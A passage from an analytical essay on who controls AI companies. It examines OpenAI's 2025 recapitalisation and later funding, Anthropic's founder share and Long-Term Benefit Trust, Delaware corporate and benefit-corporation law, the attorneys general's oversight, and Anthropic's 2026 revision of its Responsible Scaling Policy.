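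OpenAI's need for money soon put pressure on the arrangement. Microsoft eventually invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* recounts that news broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control and take equity worth billions. The next month, investors put in $6.6 billion, reportedly with the right to ask for it back if OpenAI did not convert within two years.

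In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The nonprofit would receive shares but no longer run the business. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the conversion, estimates that the nonprofit would have received between 9% and 19% of the company, based on a rumoured value of $30 billion for its shares. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling assets. OpenAI's board refused, but the offer made it harder to argue that $30 billion was a fair price.

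In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI also needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities. In May, after talks with both, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all. By September it was also promising the nonprofit a stake worth more than $100 billion.

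OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and everyone with an interest in the business received ordinary shares in OpenAI Group without any limit on profits. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the stakes, which imply a total value of about $500 billion:

| Holder | Stake at closing | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a warrant | $130 billion |
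| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The warrant gives the Foundation a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The number of shares depends on how far the price exceeds that level. If the company issued no more shares, a tenfold rise would value it at about $5 trillion. OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant could provide. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation's shares were worth $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares, probably the warrant, were worth $26.8 billion.

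### Whether the nonprofit got a fair price

Under the old structure, if an early investor's $1 billion had grown to $150 billion, the investor would have kept $100 billion and the nonprofit would have received $50 billion. Now the investor keeps all of it. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thezvi argues that the nonprofit held most of the rights to OpenAI's future profits and gave them up for too little. According to Transformer, he thinks a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company.

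Much of the disagreement is about how likely extreme success is. Microsoft's $135 billion stake was worth about ten times what it had invested, far below a cap of 100 times, though later investors reportedly had lower caps. The nonprofit would have received money from the caps mainly if OpenAI had become far more valuable than it was in 2025. Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy should value the right to that money highly.

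In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), emphasises that the Foundation now has a way to get large resources before AGI arrives. This is an advantage, because money that arrives after AGI cannot pay for preparing for it. OpenAI also says that independent financial advisers helped the board, which approved the terms unanimously. But most of the nonprofit's directors were also going to run the new company, and outsiders cannot work out the full price because of the undisclosed warrant. The 26% stake alone looks too low if extreme success is even moderately likely, and the warrant may or may not make up the difference.

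The nonprofit did much better than it would have under the December 2024 plan, because it received more equity and kept control. Investors got the shares with unlimited returns that they wanted. According to Fortune, the new agreement also lifted a restriction on raising capital that dated from the 2019 deal with Microsoft. SoftBank completed its investment even though it could not choose directors, so the profit limits may have bothered it more than the nonprofit's control.

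### OpenAI's funding in 2026

OpenAI raised much more money once it had ordinary shares to sell. In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). By the end of March the round had grown to $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money, so the new investors were due about 14% of the company.

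In June OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". By September it was looking for private money instead. Investors were offering to buy at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026).

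The market for AI companies then weakened. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that OpenAI had wanted at least $30 billion but had received about $11 billion by November 6. The total later reached $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which describes the round as a step towards a listing in 2027.

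If investors pay everything they promised in March, and OpenAI has issued no other shares, the Foundation's stake falls from 26% to about 22.3%. The November round reduces it to about 22%. At the November valuation, those shares would be worth around $275 billion, more than twice their value in October 2025. The smaller stake does not change the Foundation's power to appoint the directors, because that power comes from OpenAI's Class N stock.

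SoftBank has built up a large stake in OpenAI without gaining comparable power. It had invested $64.6 billion for about 13% of the company by October 2026, according to Arab 48's *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس* (2026).

The November investors bargained mainly over the price and size of the round, and reports of the talks do not mention any demand to weaken the Foundation. This fits Bengtsson and Sensoy's findings, because OpenAI's valuation was still nearly 50% higher than in March. The Foundation would be at greater risk if OpenAI had to raise money at a lower valuation than before. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it cannot easily wait for better terms.

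The Foundation's board could agree to give up OpenAI's Class N stock in return for a rescue. Most of those directors would probably also be responsible for keeping OpenAI Group in business, so they would have the same reason to surrender the right as the early investors in the $20 million startup.

### Mergers and sales at xAI and DeepMind

A merger can replace all of a company's control rights at once. Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, as a Nevada public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2023. In August 2025 CNBC reported, citing state records, that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024. The change was so little known that Transformer still described xAI as a PBC in October 2025. Musk controlled the company, and it had no mission guardian with a separate vote that could have blocked the change.

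xAI merged with Musk's social network, X, in March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX acquired the combined business in February 2026. The deal reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. xAI's shareholders received SpaceX shares, so the rights they had held in xAI mattered only if SpaceX agreed to reproduce them.

Shortly before the merger, the Saudi company Humain invested $3 billion in xAI, which made it a significant minority shareholder, according to Nairametrics. At the merger's valuations, $3 billion was worth 1.2% of xAI but only 0.24% of the rocket company that owned xAI after the merger. The merger would have made xAI's investors shareholders in an ordinary corporation even if xAI had still been a PBC.

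DeepMind's founders tried to gain control rights after they had sold their company. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, reportedly for about $650 million. The founders got a promise of an ethics board, but no shares with special votes. They spent years asking Google for more autonomy, and their proposals included a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had ended without success.

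By then the founders had little to bargain with. Google owned DeepMind and paid for its research. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent group wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. The founders could threaten to leave, but like the founder in Aghion and Bolton's model, they could not afford to buy control from an owner who wanted to keep it. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, now runs a much larger organisation that is still part of Google. The founders might have secured stronger rights in 2014, when they could still have refused to sell.

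### How Anthropic's founders gained votes

Anthropic's founders secured their special share before the company listed, taking an opportunity that DeepMind's founders had missed. Founders in Ewens and Malenko's study usually lost control as their companies raised more money, but Anthropic's founders gained it despite their small stakes.

Anthropic had a very strong bargaining position. According to The Next Web, its sales were running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026. Its revenue in the latest quarter was over $11.5 billion, up from $787 million a year earlier, and it reported positive adjusted operating income. Banks were competing for roles in the listing, and Anthropic was arranging to borrow more than $10 billion from them, up from $2.5 billion the year before. It had enough cash to delay the listing for some time if investors refused to accept the founders' share.

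This fits what Aghion and Bolton's model predicts for a company that investors compete to fund. Anthropic's computing commitments are very large, but investors expected it to earn enough to justify them, so they believed they would get their money back even without controlling the company.

The earlier investors also had reasons to accept the founders' share of control. Venture contracts typically require investors to exchange their preferred stock for ordinary shares when a company lists, as Broughman and Fried explain, so they lose their vetoes then anyway. They also get shares that they can eventually sell to anyone. If an investor's stake has grown tenfold and founder control reduces its value by 5%, blocking the listing to avoid that loss would risk a much larger profit.

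Public investors had no contract to renegotiate, so they could respond only by offering less or not buying. Expectations for Anthropic's value fell before the listing, from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, and Hindustan Times reported that some buyers were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. The whole sector was falling, so the founders' share probably explains little of the drop. The founders kept all of their 50.1% as the price fell.

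The next negotiation could go differently if Anthropic's sales fell sharply. Its computing commitments might then force it to seek a large investment when few investors were willing to make one. An investor could refuse to invest unless the founders gave up their special share. The founders could say no, but each of them held about $20 billion of Anthropic stock at the offer price, and much of that value would disappear if the company ran out of cash.

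## Who can enforce the terms: courts, shareholders and attorneys general

If Anthropic ignored its founders' special share, the founders could sue and would probably win, because the company's public charter creates the share. Many other control rights are harder to enforce. The holder needs standing (the legal right to bring a case), enough information to notice a breach, and a strong enough reason to sue, since suing a business partner is expensive and can end the partnership.

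The OpenAI Foundation has standing and plenty of information, but its motive to enforce the terms is weak because its board overlaps with OpenAI Group's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but it is hard to name another attempt.

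Standing and information depend largely on which document contains the right:

| Document | Who can read it | Who can sue over it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Anyone | Shareholders, including the class that holds the right | The board and shareholders vote, sometimes class by class |
| Private shareholder agreement | The parties, unless they publish it | The parties | The parties agree |
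| Anthropic's trust agreement | The trustees and the company, and perhaps others since the listing | The company, and large groups of long-standing stockholders | The trustees and stockholders agree, or a supermajority of stockholders acts alone |
| OpenAI's memorandum with California | Anyone | The attorney general and the Foundation | Both parties agree |

### Contracts that tie a board's hands

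Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate law makes directors responsible for managing a company, unless the charter or another part of the law provides otherwise. This caused a problem for investors who wanted vetoes. If a board signs a contract promising not to borrow without an investor's consent, the investor takes over part of the directors' job, and the other shareholders may never have voted on the contract.

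The investment bank Moelis & Company signed such a contract with its founder, Ken Moelis, when it listed in 2014. The board needed his consent for many decisions, including setting the annual budget and appointing senior officers. A Florida pension fund that owned shares sued, and in February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that the consent rights were invalid. The court recognised that the same terms would have been valid in the bank's charter, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026).

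Many other companies had similar contracts, so the ruling worried investors and their lawyers. The state legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the law. A company can now promise a current or future shareholder not to take certain actions, or to ask for the shareholder's consent first. The board must get something in return, but it decides how much is enough. The shareholder cannot enforce a term against the company if the term contradicts the charter or would be illegal even in a charter.

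The new section covered existing contracts but not lawsuits already under way, as Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* explains. The courts therefore kept applying the old rule in those cases. In July 2024 the Court of Chancery ruled against consent rights at N-able, a software company. N-able's charter referred to its shareholder agreement, but that was not enough because the terms themselves were not in the charter.

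In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling without deciding whether the contract had broken the old rule. The Court of Chancery had treated the consent rights as void, meaning they had never had legal effect and a shareholder could challenge them at any time. The Supreme Court held that they were only voidable, meaning they stood until someone challenged them and a court could reject a challenge that came too late. The time for a challenge began to run when the bank signed the contract in 2014, and the fund waited nearly nine years.

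Section 122(18) makes joint control much easier to create by contract. Two investors in a Delaware AI developer could each get a veto over its budget without a charter amendment or a shareholder vote. Anyone who objected would have to sue quickly, and someone who bought shares ten years later might be too late. Courts can allow more time if a company hid the contract, but the Moelis agreement was public from the start. The directors would still owe their usual duties when deciding whether to sign, and no contract could override rights in the charter, such as the Foundation's right to appoint OpenAI Group's board.

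### Voting agreements and transfer limits

Delaware law lets shareholders pool their votes in a voting trust for as long as they like, under the Delaware Code's *Voting trusts and other voting agreements* (2021). They have to give the company a copy of the trust agreement, which any stockholder can inspect. The law does not require this for an ordinary contract about how to vote. A proxy expires after three years unless it provides for a longer period, so a founder who relies on proxies from employees needs to check the wording.

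Limits on selling shares can bind later owners who never signed anything. The Delaware Code's *Restrictions on transfer and ownership of securities* (2022) requires the limit to appear conspicuously on the share certificate, or in a formal notice if there is no certificate. A buyer who already knows about the limit is bound even without this notice. If a sale breaches a valid limit, the buyer gets no title to the stock, according to Open Casebook, a collection of law school teaching materials.

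This supports Anthropic's warning that it would not recognise unauthorised buyers of its shares before the listing. But a company cannot impose a new limit on shares it has already issued unless their holders agree to the limit or vote for it. Whether Anthropic's stricter policy bound an early shareholder would therefore depend on what that shareholder had signed and what the company put in its notice.

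### What leaving Delaware could change

A company can move its legal home to another state without moving its offices or staff. The new state's law then governs its directors' duties and its shareholders' right to sue. Several well-known companies have left Delaware in recent years, including Tesla, which reincorporated in Texas in 2024. Lawyers now discuss Moelis as part of the wider debate over these departures (Rappaport, Lindemuth and Shapiro, 2026, *How Del. High Court's Moelis Reversal Fits Into DExit Debate*).

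Reincorporating in Texas or Nevada could make a company's directors harder to sue. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum stake, as high as 3% of the shares, that shareholders must own before they sue on the company's behalf. A 3% stake in Anthropic was worth more than $40 billion at the offer price. Nevada generally makes directors pay damages only for fraud, intentional misconduct or knowingly breaking the law.

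Delaware normally requires approval from the board and a majority of the voting stock before a company can move its incorporation to another state. Anthropic's founders could block a move with their 50.1% of the vote, or supply the shareholder votes to approve it if no other class had a separate vote. Special rights would survive only if the new charter repeated them. A shareholder who relies on a charter right should check whether its veto over amendments also covers a change of state.

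### Who can sue a public benefit corporation

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* lets only shareholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. The public purpose does not give directors a duty to anyone else. Someone injured by an unsafe AI model can still sue the company for the injury, but cannot sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose.

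Small shareholders can't sue alone either. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million when that is less. Delaware sets no such minimum for ordinary corporations. The listing therefore made a large difference at Anthropic:

| Company | Stock needed to sue | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic before listing | 2% of all shares | $28 billion at the later offer price |
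| Anthropic after listing | Shares worth $2 million | $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price |
| OpenAI Group, still private | 2% of all shares | $25 billion at its November 2026 valuation |

Many pension funds could each meet Anthropic's threshold for suing. At OpenAI Group, only a few holders, such as the Foundation, Microsoft and SoftBank, could sue alone. Employees could form a group, but its members would need to hold billions of dollars of stock between them and be willing to sue their employer.

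Anyone who sues still has to overcome a standard that is lenient toward directors. A court will accept how directors balanced competing interests if they were informed and had no personal interest in the decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Even directors who fail that test have not acted disloyally or in bad faith if they had no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. Companies commonly protect directors from paying damages for such failures, so the most a plaintiff can win may be an order to change the decision.

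The law also gives shareholders little information to use in a lawsuit. A PBC must report to its shareholders on its public purpose only every two years, and the board chooses the standards for measuring the company's progress. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) notes that no independent auditor has to check the report. Shareholders can ask to see internal records, but since 2025 Delaware has mostly limited them to formal documents such as board minutes.

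Courts have decided very few cases about PBCs. The online marketplace Etsy gave the resulting uncertainty as one reason for not becoming a PBC in 2017. Earlier this year a Delaware judge ruled that the directors of a PBC that is up for sale do not have to seek the highest reasonable price, as an ordinary company's directors would. The ruling gives a board more freedom to reject a high bid from a careless buyer, but it also removes one of the clearer standards that shareholders could use to challenge a sale.

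Shareholders can also use their right to sue against the mission. A shareholder who thinks Anthropic has given up too much profit for safety has the same standing to sue as one who thinks it has given up too little, and would gain more money by winning. The lenient standard protects directors from both kinds of suit, so it allows Anthropic's board to be cautious but does very little to require it.

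### OpenAI's promises to California and Delaware

A charity has no shareholders, so state attorneys general enforce its purpose. The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit, and Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California also supervises charities that hold assets or do business there, even if incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic has no comparable public supervisor because it is a business that no charity controls.

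Both states used this power before OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025. California agreed not to object in return for the promises in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these changes:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the mission in OpenAI Group's charter
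- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces the other rights of its Class N stock
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California

OpenAI's notice has to include all the important facts, and the 21 days do not start until it does. The attorney general can hire outside experts to review the change, and the Foundation has to pay their reasonable costs. Without them, the attorney general's office might have to examine a complicated deal with far fewer specialists than OpenAI has.

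The memorandum also requires members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee to be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group to be available every quarter. OpenAI Group has to publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, whereas PBC law requires a report only every two years, and only for shareholders. Either side can take a dispute to the state court in San Francisco, and neither can end the memorandum without the other's written consent.

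These rights let the attorney general know about a change but not veto it. An attorney general who thought a change would betray the Foundation's charitable purpose would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court. Three weeks is enough time to ask a judge to pause a deal, but probably not to resolve the dispute.

The most important gap is that the Foundation's board can still give up its Class N stock and the powers that depend on it. Doing so would probably count as a "change of control" and require notice, but the memorandum does not define that phrase. The directors would also have to justify the decision under their duties to the mission, so California could challenge it if it looked reckless or the price looked too low.

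The Foundation is also the only OpenAI organisation party to the memorandum, although many of the promises concern OpenAI Group. If the Foundation gave up control, it would struggle to make the company keep them. A lawyer from OpenAI's operating business signed on the Foundation's behalf, which is another sign of how closely the two work together.

Delaware obtained many of the same commitments, including the Foundation's sole power to appoint directors, but its announcement is less detailed about enforcement.

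| | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least 21 days, for listed changes | Advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", with no number of days |
| Experts | The Foundation pays reasonable costs | No term in the announcement |
| Regular meetings | Twice a year with the Foundation, quarterly with OpenAI Group | No term in the announcement |
| Disputes | State court in San Francisco | No court named |

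Delaware's broader wording could cover changes that California's list leaves out. If OpenAI Group moved its legal home to Nevada but kept its offices in San Francisco and copied the Foundation's rights into a new charter, it might not have to notify California. But Delaware would have a strong argument that the move was a significant change in governance.

Both agreements depend on officials who want to enforce them. Voters elect the attorneys general of both states, and a successor may have other priorities or worry about losing a large employer. The promises can also change if both sides agree. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), the legal scholar Jesse Fried said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes after struggling to list at a good valuation. SoftBank's 2025 investment put similar pressure on OpenAI's structure, but the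 attorneys general still got the company to keep the nonprofit in control, which makes them the most effective outside enforcers so far.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Greg Brockman, arguing that they had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a charity and had enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

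After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on May 18, 2026, and dismissed the claims (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

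Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He could not rely on harm from before August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim. He argued that he understood the full change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so close to its early history should have known much sooner, and the jury agreed.

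Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. An appeal involving OpenAI that reached that court by July came from xAI's separate lawsuit over trade secrets, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

OpenAI changed its structure in steps between 2019 and 2025, which makes it hard for donors to know when to sue. A donor who sued over the capped-profit subsidiary in 2019 would have struggled to prove that it would harm the charity. By the time the company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the time limit for challenging the early steps had passed. California's attorney general has ten years to bring this kind of case, which is a good reason to rely more on public officials than on donors.

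Musk had a commercial motive for suing OpenAI as the founder of xAI, and OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a rival. In 2018 Musk had proposed taking control of OpenAI or merging it with Tesla, which made it harder for him to present himself as a defender of the original nonprofit. But few donors without a business interest would pay for a lawsuit of this size, so the people best able to sue over a founding promise may be former co-founders who now compete with the company. A court has reason to be wary of the remedies they want.

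Musk lost, but the case produced information that outsiders could not have obtained themselves. Altman, Musk and executives from OpenAI and Microsoft testified, and former directors said Altman had misled them. This information may help regulators or later plaintiffs.

### Enforcing Anthropic's trust agreement

Because Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no beneficiaries, someone else must be able to hold the trustees to the trust's purpose. Delaware law lets the trust agreement name who can do this, and the agreement names the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders. Morley and colleagues do not say what percentage of the stock these groups must hold, or for how long.

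Members of the public cannot enforce the agreement. Delaware's attorney general also does not appear to have the role that the office has at the OpenAI Foundation, because Anthropic set up the Trust under a part of trust law meant for noncharitable purposes. If the Trust were a charity, a public official could supervise the trustees, but Anthropic would have to accept much more outside involvement.

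The choice of enforcers makes some lawsuits much more likely than others. The company and its investors might want to sue if the trustees appointed directors who wanted to delay a profitable model without good reason. But if the trustees were too passive, managers would have little reason to complain, and most investors even less. The Trust took seventeen months longer than necessary to fill a majority of the board seats, and outsiders who thought the trustees were neglecting their purpose had no legal way to hurry them.

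The trustees are in a stronger position when the company is at fault. The Trust owns the Class T stock, so it can sue to protect that stock's rights under the charter. If Anthropic refused to seat a director the Trust had elected, the trustees could use the Court of Chancery's fast procedure for disputes over who belongs on a board. They are entitled to resources from the company, but they might have to ask Anthropic to fund a lawsuit against itself.

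Anthropic and the trustees also have fewer ways to change the arrangement privately than before. Until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, the trustees and directors could agree on major changes between themselves. Since then, according to Morley and colleagues, such changes have needed either consent from both the trustees and the stockholders, or a supermajority of stockholders acting alone. A vote among thousands of public shareholders is hard to hold in secret, so the listing should at least make a major change easier to notice.

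It is unclear whether the listing also made the trust agreement public. American securities rules require companies to file important contracts, including voting trust agreements, with their prospectus. But the Trust is not a typical voting trust, because nobody deposited their shares in it. Anthropic had not published the agreement by early October 2026. Without the text, stockholders cannot tell how large a group they would need to enforce it.

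Listing added one new kind of enforcement. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue if the prospectus contained an important false statement, including one about the Trust's powers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can bring its own case. But securities law does not stop Anthropic from weakening the Trust if it follows the amendment rules and discloses the change.

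## Does stable control keep safety rules stable?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation hold special rights so that AI companies will make safer decisions than investors alone would choose. The case for giving them lasting control rests on five premises:

1. The control rights last.
2. The people who hold them keep caring about safety.
3. Those people learn of problems in time to act.
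4. Their rights reach the decisions that matter.
5. When one company holds back, its rivals do not cancel the benefit.

If the five premises were independent and each were 90% likely, the chance that all five hold would be about 59%. At 80% each, it would be about 33%. The premises are not independent, because trustees who care about safety will also push harder for information. But even very secure voting rights are of little use to a trustee who learns about a dangerous model a month after its release.

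### Whether the rights last

Investors would find it hard to remove the Foundation's rights at OpenAI. According to Fried and Reiter, holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of OpenAI Group's directors in any twelve months. But the Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors would gain little.

The Trust's position at Anthropic looks weaker since the listing. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three of the seven directors, and that other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but to appoint or remove that person it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. If they do, the trustees can no longer form a board majority without at least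 one director the founders have accepted, and a vote to dismiss the chief executive could depend on that director.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The safeguards it required depended on what a model could do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

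Anthropic gave up that commitment on February 24, 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the steps the company will take regardless of its rivals from the stricter steps it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to taking the stricter steps on its own.

Nobody had taken over Anthropic in the meantime, its founders still ran it, and the Trust still had its rights. Stockholders would have needed very large majorities to weaken the Trust. The board can approve a change to the safety policy by itself, though it has to consult the Trust first. Anthropic's safety rules were therefore much less protected than the Trust that oversees them.

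The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

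- Tests could not show clearly when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation.
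- Some of the safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to build. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. Anthropic rejected this option because it would have defeated the policy's purpose; admitting the change openly was better.

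Critics argue that a promise to pause matters only when pausing is costly, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching that point. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, makes the general point in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test of a company's public purpose comes when that purpose becomes costly. She also asks whether developers will loosen their safeguards further as competition grows from Chinese models that answer almost any question. Anthropic itself blamed "heightened competition" and weak regulation in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

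Some promises to delay remain, but they are conditional:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can show that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those rivals' protections, and to delay until it can |
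| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

For now, a model counts as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Neither promise to delay would apply in a close race between several developers, some of them careless, although that is when outsiders would most want somebody to slow down. A later revision made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but any company has that freedom, and it gives rivals and the public no commitment to rely on.

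The Trust was consulted about the policy change in February, which gave the trustees a chance to object but not a vote. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said the trustees might, for example, make sure that the company's leaders checked models for catastrophic risk instead of trying above all to be first to market. The policy change was therefore the kind of question the Trust existed for. The Trust had three trustees at the time, one of whom had joined the month before.

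Three of the six directors then in office held seats that the Trust filled, though accounts differ on which three. The writer loops counts Chris Liddell among them, whereas Fried and Reiter say the common stockholders chose him and the Trust chose Daniela Amodei. If Fried and Reiter are right, one of the directors accountable to the trustees was also a founder and the company's president. On either list, the three could have denied the new policy a majority by all voting against it, unless the chief executive had a casting vote.

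The trustees did not remove any director afterwards. The company's reasons are serious and may have persuaded them, so the episode does not prove that anyone at Anthropic stopped caring about safety. But it shows that people can keep their power and their concern about a risk while changing their minds about what it requires, which voting rights cannot prevent.

OpenAI has also changed the wording of its aims while under continuous nonprofit control. Its mission from 2019 was to build artificial general intelligence that is "safe" and benefits all of humanity, but the 2025 version leaves out "safe". Fried told Gioino that he did not think the omission made a huge difference, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety.

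### Who hears about a dangerous model, and who can stop it

People who fully control a company may still not know what it is doing. OpenAI's nonprofit directors had complete authority over the business in November 2022, but Fried and Reiter cite a report that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward.

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs, now has more specific powers. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks before release, or halt the release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI Group also had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over actions that concern safety and security, and send the attorney general a copy of it.

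OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and protects them from liability for doing so. A director who delayed a profitable model for safety reasons would need to justify the delay only by the mission, while a director of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have to explain how the delay balanced several interests.

The rule could apply widely, because it covers everything the committee decides and most important decisions about a new model involve some question of safety. But someone still has to raise that question. Kolter has the right to observe OpenAI Group's board and its committees and to see any extra information about AI safety, but he depends on staff and executives to bring problems to the board. The other members of his committee may also hesitate if they are directors of the company whose releases they review.

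Outsiders have little evidence of how the committee uses its powers. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until it had taken certain precautions. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. If the committee has never stopped a model, it may have had no reason to, it may have persuaded OpenAI to fix problems before a formal decision, or it may be too weak. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. OpenAI could help by publishing the number of releases the committee has delayed, without naming the models.

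Anthropic's trustees have less power over individual models, and usually hear about decisions later. The company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Under version 3.0 of the policy, its experts write the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether to go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Trust only after that.

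The one exception is when Anthropic argues that a dangerous model is acceptable because other companies' models already create much of the same danger. If this "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. Fried and Reiter describe the Trust as having no vetoes like the Foundation's. That fits the charter, but the safety policy gives the Trust a veto in this case, where Anthropic relies on the argument it is most likely to use under competitive pressure.

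The veto has two weaknesses. Executives write the reports, so they strongly influence whether the argument looks major or minor. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trustees, so it could remove the veto without their agreement.

Anthropic has strengthened the Trust's access since February. According to its list of updates, Anthropic (2026) changed the policy in April so that the Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, and the reviewers need the Trust's approval. The company must also brief the trustees regularly. Outside reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report, so a review would give the trustees a second opinion that does not come from management.

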